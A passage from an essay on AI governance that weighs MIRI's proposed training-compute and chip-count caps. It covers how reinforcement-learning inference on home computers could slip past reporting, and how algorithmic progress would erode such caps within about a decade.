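Many useful modifications to a model need far less than 10²³ FLOP, so the limit can't do much about them. The draft also doesn't cover improvements that don't change a model's parameters, such as better instructions or software that lets many copies divide up a job. People could keep improving old models in those ways without breaking the training rules.

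Reinforcement learning raises a further difficulty. A model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters toward whatever worked. Making the attempts is inference. *RL Post-Training on Macs*, the company Pluralis' account of its own experiment, reports that the attempts often take more than 90 percent of the time. Pluralis ran them on consumer Macs and used a data center chip only for the adjustments. MIRI's draft counts reinforcement learning as training but doesn't make clear whether the total includes the attempts. If it doesn't, and they take nine-tenths of the compute, a developer could use 10²⁴ FLOP to train an old model further while reporting 10²³. Negotiators could fix this by counting the attempts, but inspectors would still have trouble finding them on thousands of home computers.

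Timing in the plans therefore matters most for released models. Alexander wrote in 2026 that, if trends held, open-weight models would be as capable as Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos in 6 to 12 months. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public because of the danger. An agreement signed after such models came out would have to treat them as permanent.

### Limits that buy time

Supporters of compute limits, Aguirre among them, mostly accept these points. MIRI's researchers would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training. Supporters argue that slowing AI down would be very valuable even if the limits eventually fail.

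The arithmetic at first supports a cap on chips. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies three sources of growth: better hardware (1.5-fold a year), more spending on hardware (2.5-fold) and better methods (threefold), for a total of about 11-fold a year. If a cap removed the first two, five years of growth would total about 240-fold instead of 180,000-fold.

A cap below the frontier also sets developers back. If the largest runs are now near 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, they are 5,000 times MIRI's cap. Methods improving threefold a year would take almost eight years to make up the difference. At sixfold they would take less than five years, and at 2.5-fold a little over nine. A research ban would lengthen these times, and AI systems good at AI research would shorten them.

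Critics say a chip threshold can be too strict at first and too loose later. One reader of MIRI's proposal thought the 16-chip limit was too strict, because a cluster that size would need about 2,000 years to repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's. The reader suggested 64 chips, which would need about 50 years even if methods improved tenfold. But if methods improve threefold a year, a tenfold improvement takes only about two years, and after six years 64 chips could do the equivalent of the Grok 4 run in eight months. A limit that looks far too cautious when governments sign can be too weak within a decade, and they would have to keep tightening it on people who had done nothing wrong.

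The technical body would test legally trained models to help it decide when to tighten the limit. These tests would measure progress directly, which is better than relying on estimates that range from 9 percent to tenfold a year, but they would miss any method that people kept secret.

MIRI's researchers want a halt that could last for decades, since they don't expect anyone to learn quickly how to make superintelligence safe. By these figures, a training cap alone would hold for less than a decade. After that, the halt would depend on the research ban, which is the part they like least and can verify least well.
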